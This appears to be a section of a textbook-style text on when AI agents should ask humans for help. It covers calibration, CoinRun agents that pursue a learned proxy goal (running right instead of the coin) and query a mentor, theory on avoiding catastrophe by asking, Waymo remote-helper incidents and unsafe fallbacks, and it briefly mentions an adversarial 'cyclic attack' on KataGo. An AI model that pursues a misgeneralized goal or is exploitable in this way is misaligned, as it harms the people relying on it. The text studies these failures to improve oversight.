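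To use the rule, a system must know $p$ for its current situation. Suppose it faces 900 familiar situations, where it is wrong 1% of the time, and 100 unfamiliar ones, where it is wrong 40% of the time. The table uses the same costs as before and a helper who is always right.

| Probability of error the system reports | When it asks | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The true one, 1% or 40% | In the 100 unfamiliar situations | 1,400 |
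| 1% everywhere | Never | 4,900 |
| 6% everywhere | Always | 5,000 |
| 4.9% everywhere | Never | 4,900 |

Overconfidence and excessive caution are about equally bad here. The last system is perfectly calibrated, since its overall error rate really is 4.9%, but it never asks because it cannot tell the two kinds of situation apart.

An alarm can also be informative and still not justify asking. In the earlier example of rare failures, only 1.9% of alarms were right, below the 5% threshold.

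### CoinRun agents with a mentor

Trinh and colleagues tested whether agents that had learned to run right instead of going for the coin could ask a mentor for help at the right moments. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, and it chose the first agent's action for one time step whenever asked. They ran each method on 1,000 levels with different thresholds and compared how often the agent reached the coin when it got help on a given share of steps. They did not set a penalty for asking for help.

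Five of the triggers measured the agent's hesitation. Two used the probability of its most likely action and of the action it had sampled, two used the corresponding logits, and one used the entropy of all the probabilities. The agent asked for help when it was more hesitant than in a chosen percentage of training steps. With each of the five triggers, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and the triggers did not differ significantly from one another.

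But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. In training, levels had always ended at the wall, so the agent became hesitant when the level did not end there.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns to fit the features of training observations into the smallest possible sphere and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. It did barely better than the hesitation triggers when applied to the screen image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did clearly better when applied to the agent's internal features, but its requests had no visible connection with the coin.

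They then compared all these methods with an agent that asked for help at random times. Random requests worked significantly better than the hesitation triggers and about as well as the novelty detector. They were spread throughout the level, so some came before the agent had passed the coin. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from having a competent mentor, and the agent's own signals added little or made the timing worse.

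To find out how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two more networks on the changed levels to decide when the mentor should act. Both did far better than every other method. The one given the screen image called the mentor in 11.4% of the steps where the coin was visible and in none of the steps where it was not. The one given the agent's internal features called the mentor in 6.1% of the steps with the coin visible and 13.4% of those without it, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins were.

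The second network would have done better by locating the coin but evidently didn't learn to, which suggests that the agent's features contain little or no information about the coin. The evidence isn't conclusive, because asking near ledges worked so well that there was little left to gain from a better strategy. The result does show that features without information about the coin can support good timing if someone trains the trigger on the new conditions, but a deployed agent would not normally have that training. The results also come from one game and one training algorithm.

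### What asking can guarantee

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when an agent can avoid irreparable mistakes without asking all the time. At each step $t$, their agent receives an input $x_t$ and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the action they would take. Let $\mu_t$ be the probability that an action avoids catastrophe at that step. The probability of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of these, and the agent's *regret* is how far it falls short of the mentor:

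$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(\text{mentor's action}) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(\text{agent's action})$$

The agent never observes $\mu_t$, so it learns only from the mentor's demonstrations. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question to approach zero as $T$ grows.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into 100 equal sections, and in each section one of two actions is safe. The mentor's choice in one section gives no information about the others. If the agent asks about hardly any sections, it guesses wrong in about half of the rest. Over 10,000 steps, it takes about 5,000 wrong actions. If each wrong action has, on average, a 0.25% chance of causing catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million. The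 mentor always avoids it.

The guarantee needs further assumptions. One is *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $L$ limits how fast the risk can grow with distance. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, by standard measures of complexity. For some classes, the inputs must not be too concentrated in a few places.

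The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. At random moments, it asks the mentor what to do so that it can update the weights. Otherwise, it draws a policy according to the weights and takes the proposed action only if the mentor has demonstrated it in a sufficiently similar situation. If not, it asks the mentor. The weights make mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps any that do occur from being very dangerous.

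For two possible actions and inputs described by $n$ numbers, the regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, if one number describes each input, an agent would ask in about 10% of a million steps, with regret of about 0.01. With ten numbers, it would ask in 72% of steps, with regret of about 0.5. A camera image has thousands of numbers, so the result shows that asking can work in principle, but it doesn't estimate how much help a robot would need.

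The CoinRun agent shows how the similarity assumption can fail. If its features omit the coin, a level with the coin ahead and one with the coin behind can look identical to it, even though the mentor would act differently in each. After asking the mentor about the first level, the agent would then not ask about the second. The guarantee also only compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may be just as careless.

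Later theory extends the approach. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts in familiar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies an imitation learner that can stop when the dynamics change. One of its methods limits both the expected loss from errors and the rate of stopping, but it needs unlabelled examples of situations the expert meets after the change. *Ask to Learn* (2026) considers how to divide questions among situations so that the learner reaches a target accuracy with as few questions as possible.

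### Helpers who are wrong, busy or inattentive

In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor answers immediately and sets the standard of good behaviour. Human helpers can be slow and wrong, as has happened with Waymo's driverless cars.

On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It asked a remote helper, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, notes that five other vehicles also passed the bus and that nobody crashed. The car had asked for help in the way theory recommends, from a safe stop and with no deadline for the answer. It would have been safer to treat the reply as one piece of evidence and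 stay put while its cameras still showed the stop arms.

Seven companies told US senator Ed Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote helpers. Markey's office (2026) argues that the NTSB's investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on that claim.

Even without human advice, Waymo's cars had already sometimes failed to stay stopped for school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, some cars drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo updated the software in November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened an inquiry into the update a year later, because most of the known incidents had happened after the update.

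Remote helpers can also be too busy to answer in time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 helpers are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This works if cars need help at different times, but an unfamiliar event can affect many of them at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. They were designed to treat these as four-way stops but sometimes asked for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the surge of requests created a backlog and the delayed answers added to congestion. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 helpers could answer 140 a minute, and the last of 300 cars asking at once would wait more than two minutes for an answer.

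It is hard to tell how close the companies are to such limits in normal conditions. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven disclosed how often its helpers intervene.

A supervisor who is present all the time may stop paying attention. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked away about six seconds before the impact and looked back with one second left. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for inadequate oversight. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked recordings from the camera facing the driver's seat.

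The NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less reliably when a system seldom fails. Improving an agent can therefore make its human supervisor less effective. More frequent alarms may not help, because if nearly all of them are false, the supervisor has good reason to expect the next to be false. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, limited driving to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

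### When the fallback is unsafe

Mittag and colleagues say detection is meant to let an agent defer to someone else, intervene or switch to a safe controller. Which response is safe depends on the situation. Remaining stopped was right for the car in Austin under the school bus rule, but during the San Francisco power cut, stationary cars became obstacles. A fallback designed for one car can fail when many cars use it at once. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre for technology law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which helpers freed them could matter.

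Other agents cannot stop at all. A spacecraft that shuts off its engines during a landing keeps falling, and a Go program has to move, pass or resign. KataGo could respond to a suspected blind spot by searching longer or by defending a group it rates as safe. Such defensive moves seem to have protected an early KataGo network from the cyclic attack, but a program that defended every group would fall behind in ordinary games.

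Switching to a simpler controller helps only if that controller can cope with whatever caused the alarm. If a car's learned policy fails on ice, a backup that brakes hard may make a skid worse. Developers therefore have to test the backup in abnormal conditions, starting each test from a state in which an alarm would trigger the switch.
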